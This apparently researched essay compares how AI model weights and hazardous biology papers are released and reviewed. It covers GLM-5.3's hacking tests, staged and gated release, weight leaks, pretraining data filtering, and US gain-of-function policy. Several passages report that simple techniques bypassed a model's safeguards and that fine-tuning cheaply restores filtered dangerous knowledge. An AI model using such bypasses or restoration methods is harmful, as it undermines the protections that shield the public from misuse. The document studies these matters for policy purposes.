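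*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises Anthropic's own tests, published on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 harder tasks involving other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 failed at all of them. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. In another test, a researcher spent less than an hour over a day directing GLM-5.3, which found previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack.

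*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the tests, reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The techniques did not require altering GLM-5.3, but Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reported the next day that versions without restrictions were already circulating.

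Anthropic sells a competing product, so outside confirmation matters. Fasano and colleagues cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which twelve days earlier had rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 the strongest open model it had tested. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks even once and still trailed the leading models. The danger appears real, but nearly matching Mythos Preview on two tests does not mean GLM-5.3 equals it in every kind of attack.

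The case is a good test of the claim that someone else will publish, and Z.ai did publish a similar model. Before then, defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That figure counts flaws found, not fixed, and doesn't show how many defenders would have found with other tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models. Still, the delay was clearly useful, and there would have been none if Anthropic had published the weights in April.

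Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that as of early October, more than a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

### Why missing reports prove little

A month is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for others to discover it and publish their findings. Investigators may also never learn which model an attacker used. Hugging Face could not tell at first what kind of model had broken into its systems. Investigators learned about the hacker who attacked 14 companies because they obtained a copy of his working files. The provider of a closed model can search its own records for misuse and report what it finds, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a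 criminal's own computer. Published cases will therefore tend to understate misuse of open models compared with closed ones.

The record for biology is longer but no easier to interpret. Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to the mousepox, poliovirus, 1918 influenza or H5N1 papers. The best-known attackers did not depend on such papers. US investigators concluded that a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempted biological attacks failed. These cases suggest that practical skill has been a bigger obstacle than access to published findings, which is less reassuring when a model might supply some of that skill.

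The absence of an attack since 2012 is only weak evidence that the H5N1 papers created no risk. Suppose they created a 2% chance of an attack each year. The chance of no attack in the 14 years since 2012 would be 0.98^14, or about 75%. Someone who initially thought this risk and no risk equally likely should now give the 2% risk a probability of about 43%, down from 50%.

The lack of reported misuse is better evidence in the case of GPT-4chan. If people had used its weights to flood ordinary forums with abuse, moderators would probably have noticed, even if they couldn't identify the model.

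## Options between full release and withholding

A developer who can't rule out misuse has several choices between publishing the weights and keeping everything secret. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the decision into what to share, when, and with whom. They also ask when each kind of release is suitable, how to make the choice, who should take part, and who should run and pay for the arrangements. The plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed largely because nobody had settled who would run and fund it.

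### A paper without the weights

The most cautious way to add to public knowledge is to publish a paper but withhold the weights, as Google did with Meena. Other researchers learn what the model can do and perhaps how to build a similar one, but they cannot rerun the tests. The counterpart in biology is a redacted paper, of which the two botulinum papers are the best-known example.

Scientists at the California Department of Public Health found an apparently new botulinum toxin in a case of infant botulism. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, they kept the gene sequence secret so that nobody could make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed. The Journal of Infectious Diseases normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database, but it made an exception and published the findings without the sequence, online in October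 2013 and in print the following January.

The scientists consulted several government agencies, but the decision to withhold the botulinum toxin's sequence seems to have been their own and the journal's. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote that the reviewers had not recommended withholding the sequence or set conditions on publication. Ron Fouchier told the journalist Helen Branswell that the team could have waited for an antitoxin before publishing anything. The journal's deputy editor replied that other scientists needed to know about the toxin promptly. The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin was ready.

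Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the sequence in another journal, Genome Announcements, in December 2014, sooner than that plan implied. Nobody had yet published evidence that an antitoxin worked, but the FDA knew from colleagues at the CDC that an existing one had neutralised the toxin in early tests. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's study, told CIDRAP that this made the sequence less risky to release. Her team published its full results in June 2015.

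The redaction kept the toxin's sequence private until officials thought it safe to publish, but it also slowed the work that showed publication was safe. This was partly because the toxin's discoverers were also slow to share the bacteria. The CDC waited two years for the strain, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). Paul Keim, the former NSABB chair, praised the authors and the journal for their caution but thought they should have shared the sequence confidentially, under an agreement like those laboratories sign when they exchange materials. Instead, other researchers had to work out the sequence again from the bacteria. Keim suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date for its release, so that discoverers could not use secrecy to hold back their competitors.

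### Open or classified

The US government had no existing way to set up what Keim wanted. In 1982 an expert committee examined whether the Soviet Union was exploiting American university research. It concluded that most of this research was best left open, but that some controls might be appropriate in a small grey area between open and classified work. The Reagan administration chose not to create any. Its National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in 1985, calls for the products of fundamental research to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, the government is to classify it. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the directive was still the foundation of US policy on restricting scientific publications.

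Classification is poorly suited to most biology papers. Under a 2009 executive order, the government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls or that was produced for it, and it may not classify basic research with no clear relation to national security. Imperiale and Casadevall add that classifying the H5N1 papers was impractical because the teams had done the work in an unclassified setting.

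Officials could not easily keep the redacted details and share them only with approved scientists either. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency must give unclassified records to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies. The authors could keep the details themselves, but export controls might apply when they shared them with foreign colleagues, as Fouchier and Kawaoka discovered.

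The botulinum researchers and their journal agreed to redact two papers, so Imperiale and Casadevall go too far in concluding that under NSDD-189 redaction is not an option unless the government invokes export controls. However, the researchers and journal had no official procedure for deciding who could see the missing sequence, and the government could not have compelled them to withhold it. A 2012 policy allowed funding agencies to request voluntary redactions, but by 2017 no agency had reported using one.

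### Hosted models

Structured access lets outsiders use a model while the developer keeps the weights. They can test its replies and, if the developer allows it, fine-tune the model or examine its internal calculations. For a model that readily produces harmful text, the main advantage is that users cannot remove the developer's filters.

The filters can still fail. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a convenient interface also helps malicious people with few technical skills, and that people have consulted popular chatbots in connection with terrorist attacks. Undisclosed filters make it harder for researchers to tell what they are measuring.

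### Sending the weights to selected people

A developer can also offer access on request, reviewing each application before deciding whether to send the weights. Gating can be lighter, as when Hugging Face briefly let people download GPT-4chan after they had logged in and accepted its terms. A research-only licence adds a legal obligation to use the model only for research. It has some effect on universities and companies, because a developer can find and sue them, but very little on anonymous users.

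Sharing weights only with selected recipients preserves most of the scientific value of open weights, because recipients can run, alter and inspect the model privately. However, a recipient can post the weights online in minutes.

The weights of LLaMA, Meta's first widely used language model, leaked after a restricted release. In February 2023 Meta announced the model in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers case by case under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not recover the files. In July 2023 it released the successor, Llama 2, for general download and allowed most commercial uses.

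The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If recipients act independently and a developer wants to keep the chance of any leak below 5%, each of 20 recipients could have about a 1 in 400 chance of leaking the weights. With 1,000 recipients, that falls to about 1 in 20,000. Access on request is therefore a reasonable way to give the weights to a few checkers, but it is unlikely to contain a popular model for long.

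### The IBBIS scheme

A paper that Science published in October 2025 came with the kind of system the H5N1 papers had lacked. Microsoft researchers and their partners used AI tools to redesign known hazardous proteins, such as the poison ricin. Some of the redesigned versions got past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The study took place entirely on computers, so it did not show whether those proteins would still be harmful.

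The team followed the custom for software flaws and kept the flaw confidential while it worked on a fix. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team tested and improved the screening with four DNA synthesis companies. The team announced the flaw only after companies had widely adopted the fix. Some of the data and code could still have helped an attacker, and the experts the team consulted disagreed about whether to publish them.

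In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company's chief scientific officer describes a compromise. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive material and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer run the scheme. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work permanently.

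The scheme addresses each of Whittlestone and Ovadya's questions, including the one about money. An expert committee reviews the requests, which partly addresses Keim's worry that discoverers might use secrecy against their competitors. But IBBIS is not fully independent of the paper's authors, one of whom was on its staff. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. It has given no figures on how many researchers have applied or how long they waited, so it is too early to say how well the committee works.

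The case was also easier than most because the companies had largely corrected the flaw before the paper appeared, so a leak would do less damage than a leak of the H5N1 methods might have done in 2012. Model weights would be harder to protect this way if thousands of people wanted them, so a specialised model with a few hundred likely users is a better candidate. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a tiered system for such tools. Academic developers may be reluctant to use one because universities reward them for putting their code and models online.

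### GPT-2 and staged release

Staged release restricts when the model becomes available. The developer publishes a smaller or weaker version, watches what people do with it, and then decides whether to release the next one. If all goes well, everyone eventually gets the full model.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. It gave selected partners earlier access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) is OpenAI's report on the experiment.

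OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in its November announcement that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

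The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes how Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but later changed his mind. The two students at Brown University did publish their version in August, more than two months before OpenAI published the full model. Other developers had released larger language models by then. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field a complete test case.

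Critics had called the original decision futile or a bid for publicity, and the replications partly support the charge of futility. Still, the delay gave researchers time to study the model before most people could use it. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November, although people had had access mostly to the smaller versions, and only for a few months.

The larger problem with staged release is deciding what would stop it. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 could change its release plans. The Middlebury finding looked like a reason for caution, but the release went ahead. Unless a developer says in advance what evidence would make it stop, the stages can end up only delaying full release. Comparing each version only with the previous one, as OpenAI did with the credibility scores, also makes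 every step look small.

Biologists sometimes delay publication too, but they can often tie the delay to a particular remedy. The botulinum team meant to wait for an antitoxin, and Microsoft's team waited for better screening software. A developer could similarly withhold a model that is good at hacking until defenders have fixed the flaws it finds, but no comparable remedy is expected for a model that writes insults.

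A staged release also depends on keeping the later versions secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later, and that serious research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks, months or years.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

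The options so far restrict who gets a dangerous model and when. A developer might instead make the model less dangerous and then publish it to everyone, much as a laboratory might share a virus that has been altered so it cannot reproduce. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is weak protection because users can fine-tune the refusals away. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is stronger because the model never learns it.

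In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute and GPT-J's maker, EleutherAI, tested this with several models of 6.9 billion weights. They first used another language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on potentially dangerous biology. The stronger of their two filters then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The weaker filter differed only in the last phase of training, when a classifier was used to recheck the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

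The researchers then tested the models on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model did not see the choices together. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance, with no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

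The filtered models also resisted tampering better than models with safeguards added after training. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can accidentally erode other safeguards, did not restore the knowledge.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable text could reverse this filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expected the main obstacle to be getting the text. The dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, according to their makers, and truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble. That could stop an amateur but probably not a well-funded group,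 and a single person could post a restored model for everyone else.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal handling of the topic, prevented this, but every defence they tested failed when they combined the passages with fine-tuning. A user who already has the passage may not need a model to repeat it, but might still benefit from having it explained.

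Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering was about as cheap to reverse in specialised biological models. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights to predict the building blocks of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The largest model became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80. The missing data are easier to find in this case because they came from a public database.

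Newer methods may make unwanted knowledge harder for a model to relearn. *DETER* (2026) achieved this in tests by combining filtering with training that pushes the model away from the unwanted subject. The tests used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in and models with at most about 1 billion weights, so the method may work less well on hazardous knowledge in a large model.

Filtering also deprives honest users of the removed knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could train the removed material back in without starting again. The developer could then publish the filtered version and host the full one for approved scientists. *Position* (2026) objects more broadly that the same technique would let a government or company remove historical events or political viewpoints from a model. A developer could partly answer this by publishing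 its filtering rules, but a detailed list of what it removed might also help someone put it back.

### Why hateful speech is harder to remove

Filtering seems to work much less well for hateful speech than for specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could still draw out harmful replies. The researchers suspect that filtering works better for specialist knowledge because it consists of precise facts from a small share of the training documents, which a model cannot easily work out if it has not seen them. Insulting people mostly takes ordinary language and a sense of what people think of one another, which a model can still learn from filtered data.

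Removing hateful text from training data may make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on clean web text and varying amounts of 4chan posts, from the same collection that Kilcher used. They then tried steering, which adjusts a model's internal calculations as it writes. The table shows the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' text on one set of prompts.

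| Training data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean text only | 41.40 | 36.30 | 19.82 |
| 10% 4chan posts | 49.50 | 16.25 | 2.63 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was initially more toxic than the one trained without them, but much easier to correct. Li and colleagues found that it had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress without disrupting the model's other behavior. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the benefit shrank when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

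Steering is useful to a company that hosts its model, but it could backfire in an open-weight release because it happens while the model runs. Anyone with the weights can leave it out and use the more toxic unsteered model. Li and colleagues also got good results from further training on preferred replies, which does change the weights, but a user could undo that with fine-tuning.

The material needed to reverse the filtering of hateful text is also easy to find. Someone could download millions of 4chan posts and fine-tune a clean model on them, as Kilcher did with GPT-J. To restore knowledge of dangerous biology, they would have to collect specialist documents and might not recognise the right ones.

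## Who reviewed dangerous biology papers, and how well it worked

Journal editors were the first to decide how much of a hazardous biology paper to publish. The US government later added an advisory board, rules for the research it funds and, in July 2026, a ban on funding some experiments. Most reviewers could only give advice, and they rarely found reason to object.

### The editors' statement and the Fink report

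After the anthrax letters of 2001, many biologists feared that the government would restrict their papers if they did nothing themselves. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, writes that the chair of a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism urged biology to "lose its innocence" and start vetting its research. A 2002 law required federal agencies to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information, and scientists worried that officials would apply it to basic research.

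In a 2003 joint statement, 32 editors, most of them at American journals, voluntarily agreed to change or reject papers whose harm outweighed their benefits. The statement was partly an attempt to act before others did.

Late that year the US National Academies released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report and dated 2004. It proposed reviewing risky experiments before they began, and listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These were experiments that would:

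- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- help a pathogen spread
- change which species a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The report gave this work to universities' existing biosafety committees. These committees could catch a problem much earlier than an editor could, but their usual task was to check that laboratories worked safely. Ron Atlas, who helped write the report, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) that in his experience the committees did not think about misuse, and that scientists had not widely accepted the idea that they should.

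### An advisory board without powers

The government created the NSABB in 2004 on the Fink report's recommendation. Its members have security clearances, unlike most scientists and editors, so they can take classified intelligence into account. The board cannot stop an experiment or a paper.

In 2007 the board proposed a review procedure for all federally funded life science research. The scientist leading a project would decide whether it was DURC. If it was, the institution would assess how likely misuse was, how much damage it could do and how to reduce the risk. The board expected few projects to qualify. Successive administrations gave no official response for more than four years, and by then the H5N1 dispute had begun.

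Imperiale and Casadevall complain of the board's "long slumber" from 2012 to 2014, after its second vote on the H5N1 papers. During that time, flu researchers ended a voluntary pause in their work and published more experiments of the same kind. Editors had to judge such papers without clear government guidance, and usually published them.

### What journals found

Few editors were ready to review dangerous biology papers. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals and received 155 replies. According to Holtcamp, 7.7% of those that replied (about 12 journals) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% (about 9) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. If editors with a policy were more likely to reply, the share of all journals with a policy was lower. One editor had reviewed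 dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

Journals that screened their submissions flagged very few of them. Rappert reports that after the journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) adopted the 2003 guidance, they sent 3 manuscripts from a sample of 16,000 for extra security review. The table also gives figures from the publisher of *Nature* and from two studies in which NIH investigators searched research records for possible dual-use work.

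| Documents | Number screened | Flagged at first | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manuscripts sent to ASM journals | 16,000 | 3 | 0.02% |
| Biology papers sent to Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0.04% |
| Progress reports sent to the NIH, 2009 | 3,444 | about 100 | 2.9% |
| Research registrations at the NIH, 2004–2008 | 734 | about 12 | 1.6% |

Nature Publishing Group rejected none of its 28 papers for security reasons. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down because of their scientific quality rather than security concerns.

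These figures could mean either that dangerous papers are rare or that editors fail to recognise them. The NIH investigators flagged a much larger share, which suggests that people find more when they look. However, the study of progress reports counted anything with dual-use potential, a much wider category than DURC. The other team examined its dozen registrations closely and concluded that nobody could readily use the results to harm the public. Rappert still finds the low numbers remarkable, because the United States had spent billions of dollars on biodefence research since 2001, much of it on the kind of work most likely to cause concern.

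Even a well-prepared editor sees the work only after the experiment is over, and Holtcamp points out that by then it is almost impossible to stop the manuscript from spreading. Editors also lack the security intelligence they would need to judge a threat. In the mousepox case, neither the researchers nor the journal had access to classified information about who might possess smallpox.

### Rules for federally funded research

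In March 2012 the government moved the first check to the funding stage. Its DURC policy required federal agencies to identify any project they were funding or considering that involved one of the 15 listed agents and toxins and could produce one of the seven listed effects. These effects mostly repeated the Fink report's list, but the government left out the separate item on weapons and added two others: making a population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct agent.

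The scientists on each selected project had to write a plan for reducing the risk. If they could not produce an acceptable one, the agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the research or refuse to fund it. Berns, the NSABB member, was pleased, and noted that the board had recommended something similar six years earlier. Imperiale and Casadevall object that the 2012 policy called for an assessment of risks and benefits without indicating how to quantify either. A second policy, in 2014, required federally funded institutions to do their own reviews, using the same agents and effects.

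A reviewer can apply a list of agents in a minute. But this list omitted mousepox, poliovirus and horsepox, although each had been at the centre of a public dispute. It also omitted the virus that causes COVID-19, which Musunuri and colleagues found was still missing in 2021, after more than a year of research worldwide. The government encouraged researchers to report concerns about unlisted agents but did not require it.

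### The funding pause and the four projects

Accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at the CDC in 2014 shifted the debate from misuse towards laboratory safety. That October the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible. The pause could halt research, which neither the editors nor the NSABB had been able to do, but it applied only to research that the government funded.

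In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A funding agency such as the NIH had to refer any proposal that it reasonably anticipated would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful. An HHS group then weighed the risks and benefits and sent the agency a recommendation. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* describes these recommendations as nonbinding.

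The group reviewed four projects, with results listed in *Research Reviews*, a page published by the department's preparedness office, ASPR. In 2018 the group accepted two bird flu projects with changes, which the NIH wrote into the terms of the grants. The other two projects, referred in 2019 and 2024, had pathogen-enhancing parts that the group found unacceptable. The NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and no part of the 2024 one. The Congressional Research Service (2022) counted three projects as reviewed and approved, but the 2019 project went ahead only without the experiments that had prompted its review.

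The group therefore objected to half of what it saw, far more than any journal did. But it saw only four projects in about seven years, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies referred everything that qualified. *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticises HHS for not sharing key information about its risk reviews with the public. In 2023 GAO had recommended that HHS set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", the phrase on which every referral depended. It had also asked for more information about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied their criteria. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

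### Research outside the rules

In the United States, federal review applied to federally funded research. A company or foundation that paid for its own experiments generally had to follow only the laws on possessing and transferring listed pathogens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Canada avoids this gap by requiring every institution that works with pathogens or toxins to assess dual-use risks, whoever pays for the work.

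Preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review, made review by journals less effective. Scientists posted many more of them during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health officials needed results quickly. Musunuri and colleagues accept that benefit but warn that a preprint reaches the public before any editor has considered its risks, and that nobody can redact it afterwards. They conclude that authors must take more responsibility for consulting experts before posting. Authors are badly placed to take on this responsibility alone, since they want the credit for publishing and usually know little about security.

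Most countries had almost no system for reviewing dangerous biology research. Only 1% had adequate review for research on especially dangerous pathogens, according to the Global Health Security Index, which Musunuri and colleagues cite. The index also scores countries from 0 to 100 on their oversight of dual-use research and their screening of orders for genetic material. Of ten countries that each published more than 7,000 papers on COVID-19, six scored zero, including China, Germany and France. The United States scored highest, with 50.

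### What review achieved

Despite these gaps, review under the 2017 framework altered two projects and kept federal money out of the riskiest parts of two more. It did this before anyone had a result to publish, which a publication norm can't do.

Screening also seems to slow research less than its opponents feared. If a first look picks out 2% or 3% of projects, an institution can examine those closely and leave the rest alone. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University who thought the H5N1 experiments should never have taken place, told Holtcamp that overseeing so few projects could not stop science. He thought a serious accident with an engineered pathogen was the bigger threat, because politicians would then restrict all biomedical research.

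Imperiale and Casadevall think review is valuable mainly for the discussion it starts. They doubt that anyone can reliably quantify the risks and benefits, but think that scientists who have to discuss them may design better experiments and safer procedures. They also expect these discussions to get faster with practice. Their argument is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody records the experiments that scientists drop or redesign after such discussions. *Environmental Health Perspectives*, one of the journals that made asking about risks routine, began checking its submissions for dual-use risks in 2009, and three years later had yet to receive a paper that could readily be used to harm the public.

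### The policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House combined the rules on DURC and enhanced pathogens into one policy, due to take effect a year later. Early reactions were fairly good. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch, who had wanted safer alternatives to the ferret experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would still learn little about the risky research under review.

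The people who would have to apply the policy were less satisfied. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. They supported the policy's aims but found its terms so vague that two universities could read the same rule in opposite ways. One said that people "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also complained that the government had provided no money for the extra work, and worried that risky research would move to places with weaker rules. They came by invitation, so their views may not represent the whole profession, but they were experienced and their job was to make such policies work.

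They never had to, because President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start. The order paused federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, which took them more than fourteen months.

The NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story. Scientists do not usually consider tuberculosis a likely source of a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens directly. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards, 12 of which officials had flagged under the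 order's clause on resistance to treatment. A drug-resistant strain would endanger patients, but it would not spread like influenza.

### The policy of July 2026

The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. Its seven prohibited outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main changes are that it drops the list of agents and denies funding to projects in the prohibited category, which previously would have received a plan for reducing the risk.

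Reviewers now have to judge consequences. An experiment on any biological agent counts as dangerous if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These include serious damage to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and the US government notes that they could arise from hazardous information as well as from an escaped pathogen. Reviewers can therefore consider a new virus even if it isn't on a list. Recreating an extinct pathogen is one of the seven outcomes, so a team that wanted to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus today probably could not get federal money, although the NSABB supported publishing the original reconstruction in 2005.

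A scientist applying for a grant must first state in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. If so, the scientist and a committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the project then requires a fuller assessment, including changes to the experiment that will keep it out of the forbidden category. A single new review board for the whole government reviews this assessment and should give its recommendation within 90 days, but the agency makes the final decision. Each year, the board can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless.

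The policy also covers unexpected findings like the mousepox result. A federally funded scientist whose work turns out to meet the definition must stop it at once and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. If such a result is not recognised and reported, the scientist or the institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Publication receives much less attention. Journals "should consider" a procedure for such papers, and their editors could review them more strictly. If a journal asks, authors are to describe their precautions in a cover letter. An agency can also use grant conditions to limit how scientists share information, or to require them to warn a journal before submitting. Otherwise journal review is still voluntary, as it was in 2003.

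Privately funded research is still largely exempt. An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must now look for dangerous research funded by other sources and report it every year, but the government can only encourage other institutions to do the same. Officials will explore wider controls, but they acknowledge that stopping all such research would require a new law.

### Scientists' objections

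Lipsitch, now at Stanford, preferred the previous policy. He said the new one's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government intends to discourage all research on infectious disease. She points out that scientists often cannot predict an experiment's result.

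The American Society for Microbiology supports strict oversight but objects that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is unclear (ASM, 2026). This is a serious fault because only projects on one side of the line get a review. Dangerous research includes work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome. Potentially dangerous research is work in which experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Neither phrase has a numerical threshold, and a 5% chance might satisfy both.

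The penalties make the vagueness a bigger problem. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, fears that scientists will avoid valuable research because they are more concerned about the consequences for themselves than about the benefit to public health. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, he argues for spending on safe laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that his worry is reasonable, although officials imposed them under the executive order, before the new policy existed.

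Detailed guidance could settle some of these questions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to write it in one passage and 180 in another, and 90 days to set up the review board. Suspended projects were to stay on hold until both were in place. ASPR has announced that a federally funded research centre will run the board, but lists no reviews for 2026.

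### Computer models under the new policy

The ban applies to making or altering a biological agent. If a laboratory seeks federal money to build a more transmissible virus that an AI model designed, the policy covers that request. Purely computational research, including developing models and using them to design new agents, is still allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern.

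Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy does not give the group power to review models before release. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other executives and scientists in asking Congress to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would apply to anyone who tried to order the material for a dangerous design, whether or not they had federal funding.

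## Who reviews the release of AI models

AI developers rarely need anyone's permission to publish a model's weights. Ethics boards, conferences, hosting sites, developers' own managers and governments might stop or change a release, but most of them review something other than the release or act only after the weights are public.

### Ethics boards, conferences and hosting sites

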